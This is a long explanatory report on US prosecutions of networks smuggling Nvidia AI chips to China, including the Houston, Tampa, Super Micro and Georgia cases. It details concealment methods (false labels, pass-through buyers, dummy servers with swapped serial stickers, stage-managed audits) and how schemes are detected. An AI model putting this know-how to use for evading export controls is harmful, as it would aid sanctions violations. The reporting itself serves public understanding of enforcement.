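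Fox places the organisers in Shenzhen and Hong Kong. A Shenzhen company supplied AI equipment and helped with customs declarations, and an affiliated Hong Kong logistics company was the customer for at least some of the chips. Court documents name the Hong Kong firm as Fortune Global. The Wire China linked it to Shengda Global Service Technology, a Shenzhen logistics company that specialises in data centres. Fortune Global's website was registered with a Shengda email address, and one of its suppliers had called it a Shengda subsidiary in regulatory filings. The two companies have no common owner on paper, and Shengda did not respond to the magazine's questions.

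An employee of the Shenzhen company, whom Fox calls Co-conspirator-1, appears to have been a coordinating broker. He gave Yuan instructions, and his name was on the shipping documents of a Colorado company that sent disguised goods to Canada. He had also registered a German company listed as the recipient of another shipment.

Three men worked from North America. Alan Hao Hsu bought chips through Hao Global, a Texas company he had owned since 2014 that was dormant until October 2024. KEDT (2025), a public broadcaster in South Texas, reported that the company had virtually no assets. Gong allegedly hired the workers who disguised the chips. Yuan ran Asiacom Americas, the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing data-centre services company. Fox alleges that he joined the network only in May 2025, when it needed people to inspect a missing shipment. Prosecutors named none of the Chinese companies as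 defendants in the charges they announced in December 2025.

### Hao Global's purchases

Hsu pleaded guilty, so the account of his purchases rests on his admissions. He agreed to buy 3,872 H100s and 3,160 H200s for $160,815,000, according to Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025). That is about $22,900 a chip. He got business leads from companies in China that wanted GPUs, according to court documents cited in CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*.

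In October 2024 Hao Global bought 60 H100 baseboards for $10.8 million from Lenovo, the computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the chips were for a user in the United States, but Hao Global's buyer was a company in Shenzhen not named in the court documents. In November a courier collected the baseboards in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Hong Kong via Singapore.

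Fortune Global was the customer for the next order. On 15 January 2025 it wired $1.5 million to Hao Global, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same sum as a deposit on 300 baseboards worth $55.6 million. This time Hsu named a Thai AI company as the end user. The matching sums suggest that Hsu was passing on the customer's money and risking little of his own. In February, Commerce Department agents intercepted a shipment in Atlanta that Hsu had tried to export, and CyberScoop reported that its shipping information was wrong.

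Lenovo said that Hsu had falsified his identity and paperwork, and that it had cooperated fully with the authorities. The Wire China found no indication in the court documents that Lenovo took part in the scheme. Erich Grunewald, a chip-smuggling researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asked whether the company should have checked its customer more thoroughly. The customer, a shell company that had been inactive for a decade, was ordering more than $160 million of hardware.

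### The warehouses and the false labels

After the loss in Atlanta, GPUs that Hao Global had bought took a different route, going from Lenovo's distribution centre to a warehouse in New York in mid-March 2025. The warehouse company was working for a logistics firm in China, which sent people it called engineers to "test and inspect" each delivery.

O'Neill alleges that their real job was to disguise the chips. Gong ran the work through a chat group with 20 to 30 members and a name that translates as "stick labels in warehouses". A member with the username "4.32" asked for the chips' measurements so that new labels would cover both the barcode and Nvidia's name, and later asked for photographs of the finished work. On the evening of 29 April, a member reported that the crew had finished 60 units, which O'Neill takes to mean baseboards.

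The new labels carried the name "SANDKYAN", a brand that agents could not find anywhere else. Outer boxes described the contents as an "Adapter Group" made in Taiwan. A New York shipping company then declared the goods as adapters that needed no licence and sent them to an air-freight facility near Toronto. Fox believes that at least one such shipment, of 23 pieces, went on to Hong Kong, because its papers named Fortune Global as the final recipient. When agents visited the Colorado address of the supposed exporter, they found a shared office where nobody had heard of the company.

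One of the workers, whom the affidavits call Engineer-1, told agents that Gong never explained the purpose of the work. He said he had done four or five jobs, for cash or cheques, and travelled in Gong's car. The labels were already at the warehouse when he arrived, and he did not know where the boxes went afterwards. But he recognised the Nvidia products, had seen videos about the ban on sending them to China, and suspected that "it was not a good thing". Agents arrested him in May 2025 for entering the United States unlawfully, which gave him a reason to cooperate.

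### The undercover agent and the $1 million

On 10 May 2025 a representative of the warehouse company told agents 14 pallets were waiting in a New Jersey warehouse and 26 more were coming. Two days later a Mandarin-speaking undercover agent spent about an hour there. He watched two workers cover Nvidia's labels and asked why. Engineer-1 said it was for "export purposes" and suggested they not discuss the problem.

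Agents removed the hardware on 13 May without announcing it, and the people waiting for it concluded that the undercover agent had stolen it. Members of the Hong Kong logistics company's chat group questioned Engineer-1 about security cameras, licence plates and drivers. A member of the network, Co-conspirator-4, contacted the undercover agent over an encrypted messaging service and offered $1 million for the hardware's return. The money would come from an American company, and he asked the agent to write a fictitious invoice to explain the payment.

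He wanted an inspection before paying, which is allegedly how Yuan became involved. Yuan supplied the names of six inspectors, at least four of them his own employees. A senior employee of Asiacom's Beijing parent told a group chat that Fortune Global was a "best friend" that had helped the company a great deal. The Wire China found that Shengda had been one of Asiacom's major suppliers as recently as 2022, so an ordinary business relationship lay behind the favour.

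On 27 May the inspectors opened the boxes while undercover agents watched, and compared the contents with a printed inventory and photographs. Co-conspirator-4 then sent $1 million to a Houston bank account that the government had set up. The next morning, three lorries arrived, and Commerce Department agents came and openly detained the goods.

Later that day, a member of the group chat told the others to dissolve it and "Delete everyone". Fox does not report whether anyone did. Agents obtained the messages anyway, and the participants continued in other chats.

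Fox alleges that they next tried to invent an ordinary explanation. A document sent on 6 June set out possible chains of sale that would make Yuan's company the customer. It described a second Colorado company, which had claimed ownership of the goods, as a shell that could not survive close scrutiny, and suggested building the company a website. Yuan warned the next day that altering the documents would be obvious. On the day of the detention, he had asked colleagues what Fortune Global's relationship to the goods was. His question suggests he had arranged the inspection without knowing the full arrangement, though it does not show that he thought it lawful.

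An employee who was secretly helping the agents told them on 28 May that a separate shipment of 85 A100s was in storage at Yuan's office in Virginia. The chips left the office on 2 June, and agents followed them to a New Jersey warehouse, where the chips were now labelled as "contactor controllers", a type of electrical switch. The papers first named the German company as the recipient, but they named a company in Taipei after agents visited. The Commerce Department also detained this shipment, which was worth about $663,000.

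### How much money and hardware

Published figures for the Houston case range from $30 million to $160 million because they count different things.

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $160.8 million | Price of the 7,032 chips that Hsu agreed to buy |
| At least $60 million | Chips that Hao Global bought from Lenovo |
| More than $50 million | Payments to Hao Global that originated in China |
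| About $50 million | Hardware that reached China |
| About $30.3 million | Hardware that agents detained in New Jersey |

Hao Global received money from companies in China and, through intermediaries, from Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan. At least $1.5 million came directly from Fortune Global. Hao Global paid its supplier about $53 million, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*, so it spent almost everything it received from China on chips. None of these figures measures what Hsu earned.

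Investigators told Click2Houston that they had stopped about $100 million more from leaving the country. Hsu agreed to buy roughly that much more than he is known to have bought, so much of the $100 million was probably hardware that Lenovo never delivered.

The New Jersey goods included 91 H200 baseboards holding 728 chips in total, 20 A100 baseboards, 31 Super Micro servers and some loose or unidentified items. Some had come from a Massachusetts retailer, and one invoice showed an Australian company buying 100 H200s, so the $30.3 million cannot simply be counted as part of Hsu's $160.8 million. Agents seized more than $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash across the whole operation, according to the US Department of Justice's *US authorities shut down major China linked AI tech smuggling network*.

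### The Tampa network

The estate agency in the Tampa case, Janford Realtor, belonged to a much smaller group. Prosecutors charged four people in November 2025. US Department of Justice's *US citizens and Chinese nationals arrested exporting artificial intelligence technology* reports two completed exports, which took 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and the other of 50 H200s. (Maruccia, in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, has the H200s reaching China, but the department says that they did not.)

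The alleged supplier was Brian Raymond of Huntsville, Alabama, founder of the AI hardware company Bitworks. Fortune (2025) reported that the indictment describes Raymond as the sole owner of a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia GPUs. According to Maruccia, Hon Ning Ho, also known as Mathew Ho, acted for Janford, which Cham Li managed. 3DTested's *Four Americans charged with smuggling Nvidia GPUs and HPE supercomputers to China* reports that Ho handled the false contracts and export declarations, Li routed shipments through Malaysia and Thailand, and Jing Chen arranged delivery and payment in China, though its account of Chen's role is thinly sourced.

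Janford's money also came from China. The group received more than $3.89 million in nine wire transfers from two Chinese companies, according to *Tech company CTO and others indicted for exporting Nvidia chips to China*. About $2 million of Janford's money went to Raymond's company. Agents in the Houston case valued 85 A100s at $7,800 each. At that price, the 400 chips from Tampa would be worth about $3.1 million. By this rough estimate, most of the $3.89 million may have been spent on hardware, leaving a modest margin for everyone involved.

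The Tampa case differs from Houston mainly in the supplier's role. Lenovo says Hsu deceived it, whereas prosecutors accuse Raymond of knowing where the chips were going. If so, nobody needed to deceive him about the end user. The Tampa group also seems to have had no separate warehouse crew or inspection team, so each of the four probably knew more about the whole scheme than Engineer-1 or even Yuan did.

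### Where the cases stand

By early December 2026 only Hsu and his company had pleaded guilty in the two cases, as far as the public reports show.

| Defendant | Alleged or admitted part | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Hao Hsu | Bought chips from Lenovo | Pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025; no sentence reported |
| Hao Global LLC | Hsu's purchasing company | Pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025; no sentence reported |
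| Benlin Yuan | Arranged the inspection and discussed a cover story | Pleaded not guilty; trial delayed |
| Fanyue Gong | Ran the relabelling crew | Pleaded not guilty; trial delayed |
| Hon Ning Ho | Acted for Janford and handled false paperwork | Charged in November 2025; no plea or verdict reported |
| Cham Li | Managed Janford and routed shipments | Charged in November 2025; no plea or verdict reported |
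| Jing Chen | Arranged delivery and payment in China | Charged in November 2025; no plea or verdict reported |
| Brian Raymond | Supplied the hardware | Charged in November 2025; no plea or verdict reported |

Hsu faced up to ten years in prison at a sentencing set for 18 February 2026, according to the US Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas, in *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. The Wire China's 1 March report on the plea mentioned no sentence, so the court may have postponed the hearing. Covering Katy News reported that Hsu agreed to cooperate with prosecutors, and courts often delay sentencing until a cooperating defendant has testified.

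Yuan faces up to 20 years in prison and Gong up to 10. Both were in custody in December 2025. In June 2026 Senior Judge Kenneth Hoyt postponed the trial in a Houston Nvidia smuggling case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). That case is almost certainly theirs.

### State direction or commercial opportunism

Officials often describe these networks as serving the Chinese state. Christopher Raia of the FBI said the Houston scheme had allegedly helped China's "civil military fusion", the policy of using civilian technology for the armed forces. His statement could mean that a state body directed the network, or equally that private traders sold to anyone who paid and the state benefited because some customers were public laboratories or because it gains from any advanced chip in the country.

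The Los Angeles case is the strongest evidence of government demand. Prosecutors accuse Lui of selling servers to the Chinese government while telling manufacturers that they were for users in Malaysia and Singapore. The indictment cites an order for 27 H100 servers, worth about $7.6 million, that went from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. A co-conspirator later allegedly told a Malaysian official by email that all 27 had gone to China. Lui was arrested in October 2026, and the newspaper could not reach him for comment. Proving the allegation would establish that the Chinese government bought the servers, but not that it organised the network or told Lui how to get them.

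Text messages in the Tampa case are more suggestive but harder to interpret. Li allegedly wrote that his father had done similar business "on behalf of the Chinese Communist Party", according to a WIRED report cited in SFist's *East Bay Man at Center of Alleged Scheme to Smuggle Nvidia Supercomputers* (2025). The remark concerns the father's earlier dealings, and Li may have been trying to impress his partners. The indictment also alleges that China's military sought such chips to design and test weapons, according to 256 Today's *Huntsville man arrested in scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs*, but the reported charges do not connect this general allegation to the 400 A100s.

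Help Net Security's *Mission to smuggle $170 million worth of AI tech to China collapsed* (2026) provides more direct evidence of commercial motives, from a case against Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English. English allegedly ordered 750 servers in a Thai company's name in October 2023 and paid more than $20 million towards them, but the chip manufacturer could not verify the Thai user and the sale failed. A smaller order for another Thai company also failed. Investigators say the three men texted each other about what the chips were worth in China and whom else they could recruit.

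Grunewald told The Wire China that many smugglers are opportunists, perhaps traders with a legitimate business who notice how profitable GPUs are. Hsu partly fits that description, although Hao Global had little or no legitimate trade. KEDT reported that the Houston prosecutors did not speculate about whether a foreign government was involved.

The Houston messages also read like those of a service business. One chat group was called a "New York Equipment Label Changing Service", and a relabeller referred to the people he worked for as "the client". The cover-story document mentions 100 H200 cards "belonging to another owner", so the warehouse was apparently handling goods for more than one customer. Hsu bought for at least two Chinese customers, the unnamed Shenzhen company and Fortune Global.

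The organisers in China seem to have run a continuing business and recruited people in North America as they needed them. Fox dates Fortune Global's part in the network to at least November 2023, eleven months before Hsu's first purchase. The group found a new route within weeks of the loss in Atlanta, and someone in Hong Kong was posting printed labels to Virginia. Yuan came in for one emergency, and Engineer-1 worked by the job.

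The end customer could still have been a state body, such as a public laboratory that bought through a local dealer without Fortune Global or its North American agents learning its name. Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that quantities like those in the Houston case may be going to research institutions or military users, who generally run simulations on smaller clusters. He was reasoning from the quantity and had no delivery record. The clients of Asiacom's parent include Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, which have commercial uses for the same hardware, but nobody has shown that any of them bought these chips either.

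Evidence of state direction would be an official's instruction, a payment from a state body or a message asking for chips on the state's behalf. The public accounts of the Houston and Tampa cases contain none of these for the shipments charged. Their absence proves little, because prosecutors could win by proving only where the chips were going. There is, however, evidence of paid services, several customers and profit, and in the Houston case it makes a commercial network the better explanation.

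The legal H200 sales of 2026 are a poor guide to how much of the demand for smuggled chips was civilian and how much was defence-linked. Beijing limited imports, so civilian companies that could not get enough licensed chips still had a reason to use smugglers. Without those limits, ordinary companies could have switched to licensed suppliers, and the remaining buyers of smuggled H200s might have been disproportionately those the licence rules exclude.

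## How do agents hide the true buyer?

An agent buying for someone else has to get past several checks. The seller's compliance staff ask who the customer is and what it will do with the servers. Customs officers look at the declared contents and destination, and banks see where a payment comes from. Months after the sale, an auditor or a Commerce Department officer may visit the warehouse to confirm the hardware is still there. The concealment that prosecutors describe can be grouped into six types by what the agents allegedly falsified.

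| False element | Examples in the records | Intended audience |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's identity | Orders in the names of Thai companies | Seller and chipmaker |
| End use | Signed certificates, data-centre leases | Seller and chipmaker |
| Destination | Delivery to a third country first | Seller and customs officers |
| Goods | Unmarked boxes, false labels, dummy servers | Customs officers, auditors and inspectors |
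| Source of the money | A fictitious invoice | Anyone checking the payment |
| Answers to inspectors | A false name, a stage-managed audit | Auditors and inspectors |

### The Super Micro case

Federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment on 19 March 2026 accusing three people connected to Super Micro of conspiring to send servers with Nvidia H100, H200 and B200 chips to China without a licence. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

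According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They allegedly directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers from Super Micro as if for its own use. Press reports have identified Company-1 as OBON, of Thailand. If the allegations are right, Company-1 was a pass-through buyer, a company in a third country that orders hardware as its own and sends it on to the true buyer.

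Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth, all assembled in the United States, went on to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They announced no total for servers sent to China over the whole period, so headlines about $2.5 billion of smuggled servers go beyond the prosecutors' figures.

Company-1 grew very quickly. Citing the indictment, Gerut (2026) reports in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China* that Company-1 was Super Micro's 11th-largest customer in the 2024 financial year, with $99.7 million of purchases. That year ended in June 2024, so almost all of the $2.5 billion came in the following eighteen months.

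Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reported that the Thai company's servers went to Alibaba, which denies receiving the banned hardware. The Department of Justice did not name a Chinese customer or mention a military one when it announced the charges.

Sun is the only one of the three defendants to have pleaded guilty. On 8 October 2026 he admitted four conspiracy counts. Three match the March indictment: violating export controls, smuggling goods out of the United States and defrauding the government. The fourth is conspiracy to obstruct justice, The Indian Express reported. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) describes the plea as part of a deal with prosecutors. Nobody has disclosed whether Sun agreed to testify. His sentencing is on 8 September 2027, several months after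 Liaw's trial, which would leave time for him to testify there.

Sun has pleaded guilty, but his plea proves nothing against Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty and is free on a $5 million bond. Chang has not appeared in court. Reports of Sun's plea don't specify which details of the scheme he admitted, so most of what follows is still alleged.

Rubenfeld (2026) reported on 10 June, in *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*, that Liaw's trial had moved to March 2027. Liaw's lawyer had told the court that a grand jury had subpoenaed Super Micro, and that the company's response might produce documents useful to the defence. Tom's Hardware gave the original date, 2 November 2026, in *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty* and repeated it in October, after the trial had been moved.

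### The buyer's identity

A seller checks a customer's name against the Entity List and asks whether the company is headquartered in China, so an agent needs a name that passes both checks. Some agents use companies with little real business, such as Janford Realtor, the Tampa estate agency. Company-1 was a much better cover than Janford because it was a regular customer and its executives could answer the seller's questions. A defence-linked buyer may also have several names of its own, as one Chinese military university does.

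Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English allegedly tried to do the same thing with less support. The case against them rests on complaints issued in Georgia in March 2026. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, the three men used the names of two Thai companies, but English only "purported" to act for the companies, which may not have known about it.

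In June 2023, Kelly wrote in a group chat called "GPU Partnership" that "they" needed more details about English's company, its customers and its revenue for background checks. He pointed out that CDW, a large American reseller, had a nice website and public earnings reports. English replied, "I'm not breaking my back," and added, "I fake these weeks ago."

English allegedly placed the first order, worth about $170 million, with a Californian hardware company in October 2023. Of the 750 servers in the order, 600 contained a chip that needed a licence for export to China.

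In January 2024, with a compliance review approaching, English damaged the cover story by asking the seller to add Zheng and Kelly to their email correspondence. The seller replied that Zheng's company was based in China, and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was copied in. It also reminded English that American companies could not sell the hardware to businesses headquartered in China.

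The sale fell through after the chip manufacturer's own check in early February. English's second attempt, in April, was for 500 servers.

Between the two orders, Kelly drafted a message inviting readers to act as "a pass through partner". It mentioned "a few customers in China" and described China as "a banned country for distribution". Twenty-eight minutes after receiving the draft, Zheng told Kelly to remove every reference to China because it would attract the US government's attention. Kelly answered that other people had already been told much the same thing. In a message that is now part of the government's case, Zheng replied, "We just talk about it, no one can hold it as evidence[] against ..."

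The three men are presumed innocent. The seller and the chipmaker stopped the first sale about two years before anyone was arrested. They could do this without knowing who the true buyer was, because they noticed that the Thai customer could not be found and that the people speaking for it were somewhere else.

### The end use

Sellers of advanced chips ask customers to sign a statement about where the hardware will go and who will use it. English allegedly signed two. In an "Advanced Computing Certification" for the first order, English stated that the servers were not destined for China or any other country under heightened export rules. In the End User Certification for the second order, English named the Thai company as the end user.

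A certificate does little to stop someone willing to lie, but it records a specific, signed statement that investigators can compare with what the signer said elsewhere. In July 2023, three months before the first certificate, Zheng sent the group a message about what the chips were worth in China.

In the Super Micro case, Company-1's orders grew until compliance staff could reasonably ask where a company of its size was putting so many servers. A customer that really uses them needs a building with enough power and cooling. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, describes the allegation that Chang helped to produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space.

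In both cases, the paperwork listed a Southeast Asian company as the end user of the servers. That would hide the true buyer's country, its owner and any military connection. An agent buying for a weapons institute could submit the same certificate as one buying for an internet company, so false certificates don't help investigators tell the two apart.

A false statement about the end user may also break the law in the country where it is made. In November 2026, Singapore's authorities said they were investigating possible false declarations in server purchases, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*. The Home Affairs Ministry said Super Micro had given only limited help. The company replied that it had been responsive.

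### The destination

Transshipment means sending goods through a third country on the way to their real destination. Many of the servers in the Super Micro case were assembled in the United States, shipped to the company's facilities in Taiwan, then sent to Company-1 in Southeast Asia and finally to China. Only the last leg was undeclared, so a customs officer who compared the boxes with the documents before then would have found nothing wrong. Exports to Thailand did not need a licence until November 2026.

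The method is much older than the AI chip controls, and an earlier case involved Super Micro. In 2006 the company pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran. As Gerut describes, it had sent servers and components there through a distributor in Dubai on six occasions between 2001 and 2003. The Commerce Department also charged it with stating on export declarations that no licence was needed. Super Micro paid three government departments a total of about $455,000. The case did not name Liaw or the company's other founders.

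In January 2025 the US government announced wider licence requirements that were due to start on 13 May, but it withdrew them before they took effect. The new indictment alleges that Liaw texted an executive at Company-1, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" and promised a few days later to ship an order of B200s by February. The $510 million of servers that prosecutors say went to China left in the weeks around the deadline.

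The texts are weaker evidence than they may look, because the new rules would have affected lawful sales too, so a seller with a genuine Thai customer would also have hurried. The group's encrypted messages are better evidence of the destination, if prosecutors have described them accurately. Prosecutors say the defendants, the brokers and Company-1's executives discussed in those messages how many servers to order and where in China to send them.

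### The goods

Agents have disguised restricted hardware as ordinary goods and made worthless hardware look like restricted servers.

In the Houston case, the goods carried "SANDKYAN" labels. In the Super Micro case, a logistics company allegedly took servers out of the manufacturer's packaging, which would have identified the contents to anyone handling it, and put them in unmarked boxes before they left for China.

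Once the real servers had gone, Company-1 had none in its warehouses to show an auditor. Prosecutors allege that the group put "dummy" servers in their place, non-working physical replicas in Super Micro boxes. After Super Micro's own auditors came in August 2025, Sun reported that the audit had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Gerut puts the number of replicas in the hundreds, and the Department of Justice puts it in the thousands. Sun's figure is consistent with the department's if most of the audited units were replicas.

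Even 2,107 servers would have been only part of what Company-1 bought. The H100 servers in the Los Angeles case cost about $281,000 each. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy nearly 8,900 servers, and the audited units would be about a quarter of the total. The share would be higher if many of the servers held the more expensive B200.

The Commerce Department planned its own visit for December 2025, a post-shipment verification in which an officer checks that exported goods are where the exporter said they would be. Before the officer arrived, Sun and a broker allegedly unpacked some of the replicas from August, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and put the replicas back in Super Micro's boxes. Serial numbers let an inspector match a particular machine to the manufacturer's records. Tom's Hardware reported that the stickers came from the real servers,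 but the department did not give their source in its announcement.

Surveillance cameras in the warehouse recorded the work, and prosecutors published stills that they say show Sun and the broker. Replicas like these could pass inspection if inspectors only counted boxes and read stickers, but not if they tried to switch a replica on.

### The source of the money

Of the six groups, money is the least documented in the public records. An order supposedly for a Thai or American user looks suspicious if a company in Shenzhen pays for it, so agents have a reason to route the payment through another payer. Hao Global, the Texas company in the Houston case, received part of its money this way, but the matching $1.5 million payments into and out of its account still linked its Lenovo order to a customer in Hong Kong.

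The clearest example of a false explanation for a payment is the fictitious invoice the Houston network wanted from the undercover agent. It almost certainly could not have worked, because the money was going to an account the government had set up.

In the Super Micro case, the seller apparently had no mismatch to notice, because Company-1 ordered and bought the servers in its own name. Prosecutors have said little in public about who supplied the money. The Chinese customers probably supplied much of it, since a company that spent under $100 million with Super Micro in one financial year seems unlikely to have been able to pay for $2.5 billion of servers from its own resources soon afterwards. The payments passed through New York banks, which is one of the case's links to Manhattan.

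English paid a deposit of more than $20 million in the name of the Thai company, and the department has not said where the money came from.

### The answers given to inspectors

Even an honest inspector's inspection can fail if other people control what the inspector sees. According to the indictment, Super Micro's compliance team began an audit of Company-1 in late 2024, and Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor from Super Micro's staff to carry it out. Chang also allegedly worked with Company-1's executives to manage access to the sites.

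The August 2025 audit was meant to be stricter. Sun allegedly estimated that staging it would take about 100 people, with forklift operators, arranged meals and a 20-seat shuttle bus between the hotel and the warehouse. During the audit, Super Micro's compliance worker was elsewhere, "enjoying entertainment" that Company-1 had paid for. Sun told Liaw that it had gone smoothly. Liaw allegedly replied, "That's spectacular!" and placed new orders within days.

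The December visit was harder to manage because the inspector was a Commerce Department officer. Sun allegedly told the officer that his name was "Michael" and that he worked for Company-1's law firm, and then answered questions about servers that were already in China. If the camera footage shows what prosecutors say it does, it contradicts that story, since someone from the law firm would have had no reason to handle stickers in the warehouse beforehand.

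Text messages exposed much of the rest, including Sun's staffing plan and the report to Liaw after the audit, and group chats exposed the Houston cover story. Organising a false inspection takes a lot of coordination, which people do by phone, and this leaves a written record.

### Insiders at the seller

The Thai plot and the Super Micro case relied on similar lies, yet English received no servers and Company-1 received about $2.5 billion worth, most likely because Company-1 allegedly had help inside the seller. As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance team put shipments on hold and started audits. Prosecutors say Liaw, a board member, and Chang, a regional manager, then worked to have the holds lifted and to undermine the audits. Insiders in those positions could do that, while English, an outsider, had to answer the seller's questions by email.

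Two cases are not enough to establish the pattern, and a scheme that never attracted suspicion would not appear in court records. The Tampa case, in which the alleged supplier is a defendant, gives some support.

Liaw also received warnings from within the group, according to Gerut. In March 2025 the Company-1 executive sent Liaw a news article about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips to China and wrote, "I'm very concerned Wally." Liaw allegedly tried to reassure the executive and kept asking about GPU orders. In August a broker sent a link to a Justice Department announcement of more arrests, and Liaw replied with a row of sobbing emojis.

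Super Micro says it was deceived. It is not a defendant, as it pointed out in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) on the day the indictment was unsealed. Its independent directors investigated with an outside law firm and forensic accountants. They reported in August that they had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme or that the company had sold controlled products to banned customers.

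Both findings are narrower than they sound. Liaw had left by then, so he was not a current manager. The second is compatible with the indictment, because the alleged customer on paper was Company-1, and nobody has said that Company-1 was banned. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) notes that an earlier internal review in 2024 examined 11 export transactions and found no sign of diversion, when the alleged scheme was already running. After the latest investigation, the company dismissed several people in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its policies or code of conduct. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, has asked the company for documents about the customer in the indictment.

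Taiwan has also opened cases. In July 2026 Taiwanese authorities detained four Super Micro employees for questioning about sales to a technology company. Tom's Hardware reported that investigators had raided some of the company's offices and the homes of six people. Super Micro denied that investigators had raided its premises and said it had given the police access to the employees' workstations and devices.

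Prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, later indicted nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300, the successor to the B200. The servers would hold 1,040 chips if each had the usual eight. Insiders at sellers were allegedly involved in that case too.

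## How do suspicious purchases come to light, and how many are missed?

Most known schemes were discovered when someone compared the paperwork with something they could check themselves. This can happen at about seven points: the seller's checks on its customer, the bank's handling of the payment, the export declaration, customs, an official visit after delivery, a repair request, and a tip from someone who knows about the scheme.

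### From the order to the tip-off

Sellers have the first chance to spot a suspicious purchase. In the Georgia case, the seller and the chipmaker stopped a $170 million order before any servers shipped. In another case, Lenovo's compliance staff accepted Alan Hao Hsu's story about an American user. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a research group's estimate of smuggling, cites a $120 million order from a broker calling himself William that was so large that Nvidia insisted on inspecting the installation. Epoch AI still counts William's 2,400 chips as smuggled, so the inspection apparently didn't prevent the smuggling.

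Banks have contributed less, at least as far as is publicly known. The matching $1.5 million payments in the Houston case helped investigators once they had the records, but The Wire China does not credit any bank with raising the alarm. Banks can see who paid whom, but they rarely see what was shipped.

Exporters fill in their own declarations, so a false one is seldom detectable on its own. Comparing two countries' records works better, though it can reveal only a smuggling route and not the shipper. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Chinese importers break no Chinese law by declaring the servers, but a Malaysian exporter who has promised not to resell them has a strong reason to declare them as something else. Countries also record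 trade differently, and Epoch AI claims only that the pattern is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggling.

Customs officers can stop goods only within their jurisdiction. US agents detained Hsu's second shipment in Atlanta, but his first had already reached Hong Kong. Outside the United States, enforcement depends on other countries, which may have no applicable law. Malaysia's government admits that it has no specific law against re-exporting these chips, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026).

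Serial numbers can also help trace diverted hardware. A rack holding 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, turned up in a Shanghai data centre, and the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte traced its serial numbers to a customer in Malaysia. Gigabyte said on 30 November 2026 that it had legally shipped the rack as a sample in late 2025 and had signed agreements barring resale to restricted destinations. The agreements gave Gigabyte grounds to cut the customer off, but no way to detect that the rack had been moved.

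A repair request would also give the manufacturer a serial number. Nvidia says it provides no support or repairs for restricted products, and presents this as a deterrent. It probably is one, but it also gives the owner of a smuggled server little reason to contact Nvidia.

Informants did more than any document to expose the Houston network. The warehouse company told agents about the pallets in New Jersey, and one of Benlin Yuan's employees told them about the A100s in Virginia. Erich Grunewald, who researches chip smuggling, told The Wire China that the government should be able to reward people who come forward, perhaps with a share of the penalty. The Senate has passed a bill to create a whistleblower programme, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026). The vote was on 20 May 2026, and the legislative tracking site wtfvote.us,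 in *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025), lists the bill as "held at the desk", meaning the House has received it but not acted.

### The Commerce Department's warning signs

Much of the work of spotting disguised buyers falls to sellers. On 13 May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which lists eleven warning signs for them to look for. BIS does not explain each one, so the second and third columns below are inferences.

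| Warning sign | What it may be evidence of | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The customer received no advanced chips before October 2022 | A firm that entered the trade to supply buyers shut out by the controls | Many AI companies are younger than that |
| The customer received some before October 2022 and far more since | An established company now buying for others | Demand for AI hardware rose everywhere |
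| A home address, no other place of use, and more chips than one person needs | A straw purchaser | The founder registered the firm at home |
| Little online presence, or English and foreign-language websites that differ suspiciously | A front company | A new firm with a careless web designer |
| No known installation address, or no clear answer about the headquarters or parent company | A hidden destination or a Chinese owner | The customer has not chosen a site |
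| The final recipient is a freight forwarder, a bank, a mail centre or an unrelated retailer | Goods that will travel on | The recipient is storing them for a real user |
| The address matches or resembles that of a blacklisted party | A blacklisted party under a new name | Unrelated tenants share a building |
| The end user's address is a law office, a virtual office or a shipping company | An end user that exists only on paper | Small firms rent such addresses |
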